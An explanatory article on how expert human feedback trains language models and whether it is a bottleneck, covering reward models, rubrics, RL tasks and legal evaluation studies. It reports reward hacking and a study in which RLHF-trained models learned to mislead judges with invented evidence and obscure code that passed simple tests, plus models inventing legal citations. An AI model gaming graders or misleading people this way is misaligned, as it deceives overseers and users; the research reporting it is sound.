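# Expert human feedback as a bottleneck in training AI for law, medicine and software security

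## How human judgements train a language model

A large language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but poor at doing what users want, because it has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions. Developers then use a second stage, called post-training, to make it better at this, relying heavily on people's judgements of its answers.

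Nearly anyone can give those judgements for everyday requests. Deciding whether a legal argument holds, clinical advice is safe or a piece of code is secure takes someone qualified in the field, whose time is scarce and costly. Expert feedback means the judgements, corrections or grading criteria that such people supply for training or testing a model. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, call specialists' skills and tacit knowledge "the bottleneck to further AI progress". All three write for Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, though it may still be true. Testing it requires knowing how human judgements are used in training.

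### One choice, followed to the model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan five weekday dinners for a family of four, with no nuts and for under $90 of groceries. The model produces somewhat different text each time it runs, so the developer has it write two plans. Plan A serves chicken three times. Plan B is more varied, but Thursday's noodles have a peanut sauce. A person reads both and picks A.

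That pick is a preference comparison, a judgement of which of two answers is better. The person gives no reason, score or plan of their own. Picking Plan A also doesn't mean that it is good. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on this kind of training, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Developers ask for choices anyway because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

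Language models learn from human judgements through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL needs a score for every attempt, and there are far too many attempts for people to score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced this problem with simulated robots and Atari games, where a program may need thousands of hours of practice. They trained a second program, a reward model, on human judgements to predict the score a person would give, and used its predictions as the scores. Contractors with no special training compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over each choice. Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, with feedback on less than 1% of what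 the program did.

To get from choices to scores, the reward model gives each answer a number, r, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links those numbers to the chance that a person prefers one answer to another:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores Plan A at 1.5 and Plan B at 0.5, the gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win in much the same way.

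Once the person has chosen, the training procedure computes a penalty, or loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. Here the person chose A, which the reward model had given a 73% chance, so the loss is about 0.31. If the scores had been reversed, A would have had only a 27% chance and the loss would have been about 1.31. The procedure then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which means raising A's score relative to B's. The adjustment to the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability given to the losing answer, which is 0.27 here and would have been 0.73 with the scores reversed, so a choice that contradicts the reward model's prediction changes it more. After training on many thousands of choices, the reward model can score dinner plans that nobody has read.

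In the last step, the language model answers a new request, the reward model scores the answer, and the RL algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters based on that score. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, the best-known early example, which is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking is efficient because an ordering of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and an ordering of nine contains 36. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The RL stage then used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

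The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a measure known as inter-rater agreement. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements were not in their training data with 69.6% accuracy. The researchers also penalised the language model for drifting from its starting point, because a model optimised too strongly for a learned score ends up exploiting the score's errors. Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had screened these contractors for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for skill at spotting harmful text, which does not establish expertise in a field such as medicine.

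### From a choice to a list of criteria

A preference comparison doesn't record the reason for the preference. Suppose a person rejects meal plan B because of its peanut sauce, and plan A happens to serve chicken three times. The reward model receives only the choice of A, so it may learn to favour chicken. With enough comparisons it may learn the true reason, but it may not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

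A rubric puts the reasons for a judgement in writing, as a list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to score an answer. It is usually written for one task. The table below shows a rubric for the dinner request, using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
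| No dish contains nuts | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Groceries cost under $90 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| No main ingredient appears more than twice | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| The plan includes a shopping list | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

The score is the sum of the weights an answer earns, divided by the sum of all the weights. Plan A gets 2.3 out of 3.0, or 0.77, and Plan B gets 2.0 out of 3.0, or 0.67. Those scores are too close, given that Plan B could put someone with an allergy in hospital. Raising the weight on nuts to 5 changes the scores to 0.90 and 0.29. Choosing the weights is therefore as much a judgement as choosing the criteria, and in medicine or law it takes someone who knows which mistakes are serious. Some rubrics also use negative weights, which subtract points for things an answer should not contain.

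A person writes the rubric once, and an automated grader, a program or language model that scores answers in place of a person, then applies it to as many answers as the training run produces. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model marks each criterion as met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to every prompt and used a small OpenAI model as the grader. A language model wrote most of the training rubrics, working from reference answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, their best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the same grader's ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up fixed weights,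 which the researchers found brittle by comparison.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the expert's criteria reach the model only through a machine grader's interpretation of them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a strong dependency on the grader's quality. The experiments in *Judging the Judges* (2026) support this, since changing the grader changed the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same.

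### From criteria to a task with its own grader

A verifiable reward is a score that a machine can compute reliably without a person reading the answer, for example by checking whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing the reward model in the older method with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues observe that this is mathematically a rubric with a single criterion.

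The dinner request can take this form too, with some work. A developer builds a copy of a supermarket's website, with prices and ingredient lists, and instructs the model to fill a basket for five nut-free dinners for four people for under $90. When the model checks out, a short program adds up the prices, searches the ingredients for nuts, compares the quantities with a set of recipes, and passes or fails the basket. This is an RL task, which consists of a prompt and a grader that scores attempts at it, and is often set in a simulated workplace.

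Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They give similar examples, such as a clone of Airbnb where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city. The person now supplies the task, its grader and sometimes the simulated website. This takes far longer than picking Plan A, but nobody has to read the model's attempts afterwards.

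The difficulty then lies in writing the grading program. A carelessly written one might pass a basket holding five tins of the cheapest soup, and a model that finds this trick will repeat it, because training makes whatever scores well more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as their top requirement. Even a sound program would check only the price, the nuts and the quantities, so a person or a rubric would still have to judge whether the family would enjoy the food.

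A reinforcement learning task in a professional field often pairs a simulated office with a rubric, and developers combine different kinds of grading. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses simple rules and test cases wherever answers are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the older kind of reward model with rubrics and a model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. It says this took only a minimal set of human annotations, which is in tension with the idea that human judgement is the scarce resource.

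### From crowd workers to professionals

As this work has changed, so have the people who do it. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk, Brendan Foody describes a crowdsourcing era that began around 2020, when annotators picked whichever response they preferred. Around 2024, he says, developers began looking for software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers to write tests and RL tasks. He compares their rubrics to a professor's marking scheme for an essay. Foody runs Mercor, which supplies such people to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in stressing their importance. But Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, also says that models still need human data for new kinds of task, and gives healthcare and law as the current examples.

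According to Foody, developers still sometimes use preference comparisons to check whether an automated grader's scores put answers in the same order as people do.

### What would reveal a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits the result even when other inputs are plentiful. An input can be expensive without being a bottleneck. Expert feedback is a bottleneck if a developer with ample computing power and engineers would get a better model from more of it but cannot get it. Three signs would suggest this: rising prices for the same work, orders that suppliers cannot fill at the required quality, and computing power wasted for lack of good tasks.

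A rising price per task does not necessarily mean that experts are getting scarcer. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per reinforcement learning (RL) task. They assumed 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) at $15 per million. The computing would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 if five runs reuse the task, so skimping on the task would waste the more expensive computing. The argument is sensible, but the higher price it predicts buys a more elaborate task. Rising pay for the same qualification and the same job would be a better sign of scarcity.

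Jobs and Skills Australia's *Occupation Shortage Report* uses the share of advertised vacancies that employers fill as its main indicator of a shortage. A similar measure for expert feedback, the share of orders filled, would have to account for quality, because a supplier can always fill an order with careless work or with answers its contractors copied from a chatbot. Lambert describes data companies as limited by supply, with mathematics and coding work booked weeks ahead and much of the early delivery unusable. Yet one founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. If that is right, the shortage is one of supervision, and recruiting more experts would not end it.

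The arithmetic of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, shows most clearly how training can waste computing power. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, then scores each attempt relative to the group by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the spread of the scores. If every attempt gets the same score, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hard task that the model gets right one time in ten. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and each of those failed groups uses as much computing power as one the model learns from.

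Partial credit helps because it can rank eight failed attempts from near miss to hopeless. When Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to reword search queries, only 6.5% of groups of attempts showed any spread in scores under pass-or-fail marking, compared with 44% under a graded score based partly on a rubric. Good criteria can evidently save computing power. Labs can also waste it by setting tasks at the wrong difficulty, so the people Barber and Denain interviewed ask for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Some of the waste therefore has little to do with a shortage of experts and can be reduced by setting easier tasks.

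## Why checking correctness takes more skill than choosing the better answer

The person who picked dinner Plan A had an easy job for two unrelated reasons: they only had to compare two answers, and the subject was dinner. Almost anyone can check whether a legal memo is longer than two pages, but comparing two memos can take an expert. Suppose that two memos advise a tenant on whether she can break her lease, and the better-written one relies on a case that a higher court has since overturned. Choosing between them takes a lawyer, because anyone who doesn't know about the later ruling will prefer the better-written one.

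How much skill a judge needs depends on both the form of the judgement (comparing or checking) and its subject (tone and helpfulness, or professional correctness).

### Comparing and checking the same answers

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), a small German study, had the same doctors choose the better of two answers and check for factual errors. Three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience read answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment, nearly all asked by physicians. Each question came with two unlabelled answers, one from a hospital's drug information service and one from ChatGPT 3.5. The doctors preferred the service's answer 69, 68 and 70 times. They said the chatbot's answer contained a factual error for 32, 23 and 39 of the 70 questions. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the doctors' agreement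 with each other was 0.94 on which answer was better and 0.49 on whether the chatbot's answer contained an error.

A doctor with one year's experience could therefore pick the better answer as reliably as a specialist, but the specialist faulted 12 of the service's answers, while the other two doctors faulted 4 and 5. Comparing is easier partly because a judge can ignore anything the two answers share, including errors. Checking also means noticing what is missing. One of the worst lapses a separate reviewer found in the service's answers was failing to consider that ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, can push potassium too high in a patient who also takes potassium. Nothing in such an answer is false, so the judge has to know what should have been there.

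The study had only one doctor at each level of experience, and the one with four years found fewer errors than the one with a single year. The comparison was also unusually easy. The doctors typically rated the chatbot's information 2 out of 5 and the service's 5 out of 5, and they could nearly always tell which answer was the chatbot's.

Comparing two answers is much harder when both are decent. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, about the same rate as the InstructGPT contractors on everyday requests. Agreement corrected for chance was higher on law and regulation (0.50) than on the arts (0.35), presumably because legal questions depend less on taste.

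Comparing long answers is also slow. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators with advanced degrees to rank three AI-written reports on a research question, usually in computer science. This took 45 to 50 minutes. Scoring each report for relevance, coverage and citations before ranking them took 90 minutes, about twice as long, but most of an hour went on reading the reports, which both tasks require. The annotators gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs, or 82.9% with half credit for cases where one declared a tie and the other did not.

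### When more judges can replace a better one

A developer who can't get a lawyer might ask a crowd of non-lawyers and take the majority view. Whether this works depends on how often each person is wrong and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Take a question with one right verdict, such as whether a memo's conclusion holds. Let each of n judges get it wrong with probability e, independently of the others, where e is below one half. The majority can only be wrong if at least half the judges err. On average a fraction e of them will, so the actual fraction has to overshoot its average by at least 1/2 − e. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent events, says that the chance of an overshoot of t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Substituting 1/2 − e for t gives:

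P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−n(1 − 2e)² / 2)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for n gives about 6 / (1 − 2e)². This bound is cautious, and an exact binomial calculation gives smaller panels.

| Chance that one judge errs | Judges needed for 5%, by the bound | Judges needed, calculated exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 38 | about 15 |
| 0.4 | 150 | about 65 |

By either calculation, one judge who errs 10% of the time is equivalent to roughly 15 to 20 judges who err 40% of the time. The number of judges needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their error rate and the 50% expected from guessing, so at an error rate of 45% the bound requires about 600.

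For easy subjects, this is a good argument for crowds. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, notes that pooled labels from non-experts can be highly reliable for tasks such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, while legal text often needs experts. A reward model also benefits from averaging. Even if only one person judges each pair of answers, the model learns from thousands of pairs, so random mistakes largely cancel out.

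### When more judges make things worse

The calculation fails if judges make the same mistakes. Suppose lay readers err 10% of the time on four-fifths of a set of memos, and 70% of the time on the remaining fifth, which rely on the overturned case. Their average error rate is 22%. According to the formula, 20 such readers should bring the majority's error rate below 5%. But a large panel will be wrong about a fifth of the time, because adding readers makes a wrong majority more likely on the misleading memos. The votes on those memos will also look more decisive as the panel grows, so a developer who uses inter-rater agreement as a sign of quality won't detect these errors.

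Errors of the 10% kind are random, so collecting more labels reduces their effect. But when errors are systematic, pushing judges in the same direction, a reward model learns them as if they were part of the standard. Lambert lists several that appear in preference data, including favoring flattery, favoring longer answers, and judging an answer by its opening. RL then makes the problem worse by rewarding the language model for whatever misleads the judges.

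Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this with two small models of the time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it against their own tests. The researchers already knew which answers were right from readers who had no time limit, and which programs were right from full sets of tests. They sampled 250 questions for each task and compared how well the judges did on each model before and after RLHF.

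| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on human verdicts for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

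Training made people approve the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models barely improved at the tasks. The passage model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the code passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The judges put slightly more effort into the programs written after training, spending more time on them and testing them more.

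In both passage experiments, readers approved more than half of the wrong answers. If every wrong answer were equally persuasive and readers erred independently, a single reader in the first experiment would approve a wrong answer 65% of the time, and a majority of 11 readers would approve it about 85% of the time. Expertise matters most when the error rate e is above one half, because adding readers then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A developer could hire a crowd instead of an expert who lowers e from 0.4 to 0.1, but no crowd can replace an expert who lowers it from 0.65 to below one half.

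Wen and colleagues did not vary their judges' skill, though, so they didn't show that experts would have resisted persuasion. They leave that test to later studies. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are several generations old, but the mechanism carries over to current models because any training that rewards approval encourages persuasiveness.

### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

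*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compares expert and lay raters directly, using GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. The raters judged whether each reply endorsed the user's version of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame, since this can entrench a distressed person's view. The study covered 30 posts with three replies each and collected about three ratings per reply from 94 American adults. Two annotators with clinical training rated 60 of the 90 replies. Both identified the same 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority vote of the lay raters caught 18 of these.

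The errors that survived the vote may be random rather than systematic. If each lay rater independently spotted an instance 57% of the time, a majority of three would catch only 60%. The lay raters also hardly agreed with one another about endorsement, scoring 0.08 where 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests noise more than a shared mistake. The experts' own agreement was only 0.40, so their judgments are a shaky reference too. More lay raters might have closed some of the gap.

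Across nearly 9,000 replies, telling the model to act as a friend increased endorsement, and telling it to act as a therapist reduced it. Yet lay raters gave the ordinary, friend and therapist versions similar helpfulness scores of 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn almost nothing about the difference in endorsement, and adding more raters would not have fixed this.

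Evidence on how well lay people judge medical advice is mixed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lay people called AI answers valid 87% of the time when physicians had graded their accuracy as low, and 95% of the time when physicians had graded it as high. They called doctors' answers valid 81% of the time. The 87% overstates how often lay people were wrong, because the low grade included answers that the physicians had marked "maybe". A true error rate that high would make voting among lay people hopeless. The AI answers came from GPT-3, which is now very old.

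In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found lay people more discerning. They showed 115 adults short pieces of chatbot advice on chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. The share who accepted each of the five inaccurate pieces ranged from 11% to 36%, and rejection was the most common verdict on all five. However, the researchers decided which pieces were inaccurate without a clinician. Many adults also know something about heartburn and fever, so the result might not hold for the drug interactions in the Hannover questions.

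Preferences call for similar caution in law. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice. This shows that a lawyer's approval and a client's willingness to act are different targets for training, though it doesn't show that the model was wrong.

Experts make systematic errors too. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) reports that lawyers generally preferred a longer legal document to a shorter one, but rated the longer one lower when it was labeled as written by AI and the shorter one as written by a human. Shekar and colleagues found a similar bias in physicians. Those who knew the source rated AI answers lower for accuracy, while a separate group who didn't know it saw no significant difference. A developer can fix this bias by hiding the source, but that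 doesn't help a lay reader spot the overturned case.

### Training on both kinds of label

A direct test would train one model on professionals' labels and an identical one on lay people's, then have independent experts assess both. Published work seems to come close to this but not to have done it. Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct verdicts instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Better labels evidently help, but the result doesn't show how much of that benefit would remain if the labels came from real professionals, who also make mistakes.

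*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on labels of mixed quality while learning a reliability score, β, for each annotator. The method treats each label as a blend of the model's prediction, with weight β, and a random guess, with weight 1 − β, so an unreliable annotator has little influence. On three sets of real crowd labels, it beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. It also worked in most simulations, including some where one annotator was right 90% of the time and two others only 10%.

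These annotators differed in reliability, though, rather than profession, and the largest model had 780 million parameters. In the simulations with systematic errors, each annotator had its own pattern of mistakes. The method estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels alone, so it would probably not help if the same persuasive argument fooled every annotator except one lawyer.

### Non-experts with time, search and AI help

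A sensible objection is that three minutes with no reference material is a poor test. With an afternoon, a search engine and a good chatbot, an intelligent non-expert could perhaps do the lawyer's job. They could certainly check whether a cited case exists, and might well discover that a higher court had overturned it.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 192 people recruited online answered hard questions outside their knowledge after talking to a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. The researchers told them that the model was usually, but not always, right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people researched the model's long answers online, some with research guidance from the model. With or without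 this guidance, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people using a chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have done well simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. If so, the benefit came from people knowing things the model didn't, which becomes less common with each new model.

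A review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better alone, the pair usually did worse than the AI, but when the person was better alone, the pair did better than either. This is a problem for training because a non-expert who defers to the model just repeats its output as feedback, which the developer could get without paying anyone.

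Even some background in the field may not be enough to prevent deference to an AI. Hwang and colleagues compared people judging reports on questions in or near their field with people judging reports on questions they had written about their own research. When an AI judge disagreed with them about a passage's relevance and explained why, both groups insisted on their own answer 15 to 17% of the time. But the near-experts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, while the deeper experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. With five annotators, this is only suggestive. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) makes a consistent argument, that expertise is now so narrow that a specialist may only be able to rule out an answer to a question that crosses several fields.

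The objection looks stronger if the AI does the judging without the non-expert. In the study of emotional support, two language models agreed with the clinically trained annotators' average on endorsement at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the average lay rating. The models used a list of nine behaviours drawn up with a clinical psychologist, and the lay raters used a simplified version. Without such guidance, the results can be poor. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared how well AI judges picked out bad sources in a model's answers. A judge built with experts' guidance agreed with experts at 0.79, while two built without it agreed at 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison was preliminary, but this evidence suggests that AI can replace much of an expert's reading time more easily than the expert's knowledge of what to look for.

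## What it takes to judge legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave practising lawyers 30 tasks. One concerns a memo to the general counsel (chief lawyer) of Ansys, a software company, who wants to know how a merger will affect employees' equity awards (the options and shares they receive as part of their pay). A language model can write such a memo in about a minute, but a lawyer then has to check at least five things. The errors below are invented, but each could appear in a memo that reads well.

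| What the lawyer checks | A possible error |
|---|---|
| The memo spots every issue | It covers stock options but forgets shares that depend on performance targets |
| The authorities are real and current | It relies on a case that doesn't exist, or on a superseded draft of the merger agreement |
| The rule is right for the jurisdiction | It gives another state's rule on changing an award without the employee's consent |
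| The memo applies the rule to the facts | It says unvested awards lapse, when this agreement converts them into awards from the buyer |
| The advice suits the client | It explains employees' tax bills to a lawyer who asked what the company must do before closing |

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,100 legal and financial questions with rubrics, sorts legal criteria into eight similar categories. The categories also cover procedure, such as filing deadlines, and the handling of missing facts, where a good answer states its assumptions or asks for the facts.

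An expert's overall mark may not reflect whether the authorities in an answer are real, though this seems the easiest item on the list to judge, since a case either exists or doesn't. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had seven members of a law faculty mark 189 AI answers to the exam's essay questions. The average mark was 25.6 out of 100. A law graduate then checked every source the answers mentioned and found that 14.8% of the references to statutes and 66.9% of the references to precedents were false. When the models received only the question, 34.7% of the references from OpenAI's o3 were false, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's, yet o3 earned a higher average mark (29.8 against 16.2). The experts may have noticed the false references and cared more about the reasoning. Either way, a developer who wants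 a model to stop inventing cases needs to check its references separately.

The models in this study are old, and a current model with a search tool would probably invent fewer cases. Search helps less with applying law to facts. When Choi and colleagues supplied the relevant statutes along with sample answers, the share of expert comments about missing or wrong statutes fell from 34% to 17%, while the share about weak application to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%.

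### Why the result of a case is a poor measure of a brief

Yang and colleagues explain why winning in court is a poor reward for training a model to write briefs, the written arguments that each side gives a court, even though using it might save a developer from paying reviewers. The outcome also depends on the facts, the judge's preferences and how clearly the law favours one side, so a weak brief can beat a strong one.

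*Does Lawyering Matter?* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) used the text of briefs to predict who would win summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without a trial. The best predictors were citations to precedent, including how often a brief cited cases and how popular those cases were in other briefs. The paper suggests that good lawyering may come down to good research. But a side the law favors has more cases to cite, so the dispute rather than the lawyer may explain some of the pattern. A model rewarded for winning might learn only to cite popular cases.

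Writing quality may matter even less at the Supreme Court. *Does the Quality of Brief Writing Affect the Outcome of Supreme Court Decisions?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a study by Adam Feldman and Pamela Corley suggesting that it affects the Court's decisions less than some had thought.

Much legal work also has no result to measure. Sixteen of the 30 JudgmentBench tasks, including the Ansys memo, concern transactions. If the advice on a transaction is bad, the company may not find out for years, if ever.

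### How jurisdiction and practice area divide the pool

Lawyers qualify in particular jurisdictions and usually practise in a few fields. PRBench's questions involve 114 countries and dependencies and 47 American jurisdictions. Everyone who contributed legal questions has a law degree, and Akyürek and colleagues let them write only on topics that matched their expertise. Choi and colleagues needed a different expert for each of seven exam subjects, so each answer had only one marker and they could not measure agreement between markers.

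JudgmentBench offers a rough measure of how much practice area matters, because its lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise. The published skip rates, averaged across tasks, were 4.8% for litigation and 12.7% for transactions. Nobody skipped a task on how courts treat motions in limine (pretrial requests to exclude evidence), but lawyers skipped the Ansys memo 19% of the time and a summary of a credit agreement 22%.

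These rates are lower than talk of narrow specialisms might suggest. However, both the lawyers and the tasks were American and mostly commercial. The set has no criminal, family or immigration law, where a merger lawyer would be of little use. A lawyer may also be willing to judge a memo without being competent to do so. Employers' rules and client confidentiality exclude some of the lawyers who have the right background.

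### Building a legal RL task

A developer needs lawyers for more than marking. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Mercor's Brendan Foody explains how they build a reinforcement learning task:

1. **Scenario.** A lawyer from a large firm such as Latham & Watkins writes up a situation from a real project.
2. **Data room.** The lawyer outlines the messages, emails and files that the people in the scenario would have, down to the file sizes. Language models help to write the contents, and Mercor loads them into copies of workplace software such as Google Workspace.
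3. **Question.** In Foody's example, the model has to evaluate the maximum total liability of Sterling Oil Tankers International Limited compared with Cooper Jefferies Energy Corporation under the Oil and Petroleum Act, using what is in the data room.
4. **Rubric.** The lawyer lists what an accurate answer contains, in terms that a model can't satisfy with a trick.

Mercor then has a model attempt the task ten times and scores every attempt. People and software check that the scores match the quality of the work. This check matters because a valid answer may use an approach that the lawyer didn't foresee.

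The tanker question suits a rubric well. A lawyer could write criteria for each company's liability limit, the provision that sets it, and the document that supplies the facts. Criteria for a persuasive brief or a shrewd negotiating plan would be much harder to write.

The example comes from the dataset that Vidgen, Mann and colleagues published for Mercor in *APEX-Agents* (2026). It has 480 tasks, 160 of them in law, according to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026). The tasks share 33 scenarios, so each data room is used for about 15 tasks on average. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that a language model checks the answer and any files the agent changed against each criterion, and that an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

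Requiring an answer to meet every criterion is reasonable for legal work, where one serious mistake can make a memo useless. But it also magnifies the effect of grading mistakes. If a grader is right about each criterion 95% of the time, independently, a perfect answer to a task with five criteria will pass only 77% of the time. Shorter rubrics reduce this problem but leave more of the answer unchecked. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival benchmark, reports that the investment banking tasks in APEX-Agents typically have fewer than three criteria, and that bankers found the rubrics incomplete. The criticism doesn't cover the legal tasks, but three criteria would not be enough for the five checks on the Ansys memo.

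### Comparing answers against scoring them

Rubrics that take this much work should produce better feedback than asking a lawyer which of two memos is better. Yang and colleagues at Stanford University, Snorkel AI (a data company) and Harvey (which makes AI tools for lawyers) tested whether they do. Harvey supplied the tasks and the rubrics, which legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed.

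The researchers needed work of known quality, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 respond to every task at three levels. They prompted it for work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. They recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience, 11 from two large American firms and 40 through Snorkel. From one task to the next, each lawyer alternated between scoring one response from each level against the rubric and comparing the three responses in pairs.

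Lawyers spent about 242 hours producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. The researchers value that time at $48,500, though some of the lawyers worked for free.

| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for each | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |

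The rank correlation measures how well the lawyers' combined judgements ordered the three levels. On a single task, the right order scores 1, swapping two neighbours scores 0.5 and a complete reversal scores −1. Guessing would average 0, so the rubric scores were barely better than guessing.

Combining many lawyers' judgments explains how the correlation could be 0.908 when a single comparison matched the intended order only two times in three. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and a majority of 17 independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 93% of the time. The actual majorities were right between 83% and 97% of the time, depending on the levels compared.

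Averaging the lawyers' scores helped much less with the rubrics. The averaged scores ranked each pair of levels correctly on only 53% to 60% of tasks.

The rubrics mostly rewarded things that didn't change between levels. About three-quarters of the time, two responses from different levels earned the same points on a criterion. Compared with intermediate responses, excellent ones earned more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. The scores weren't all bunched near the maximum, so the criteria were not simply too easy. The rubrics did better on litigation, with a correlation of 0.429, than on transactions, with a correlation of −0.094.

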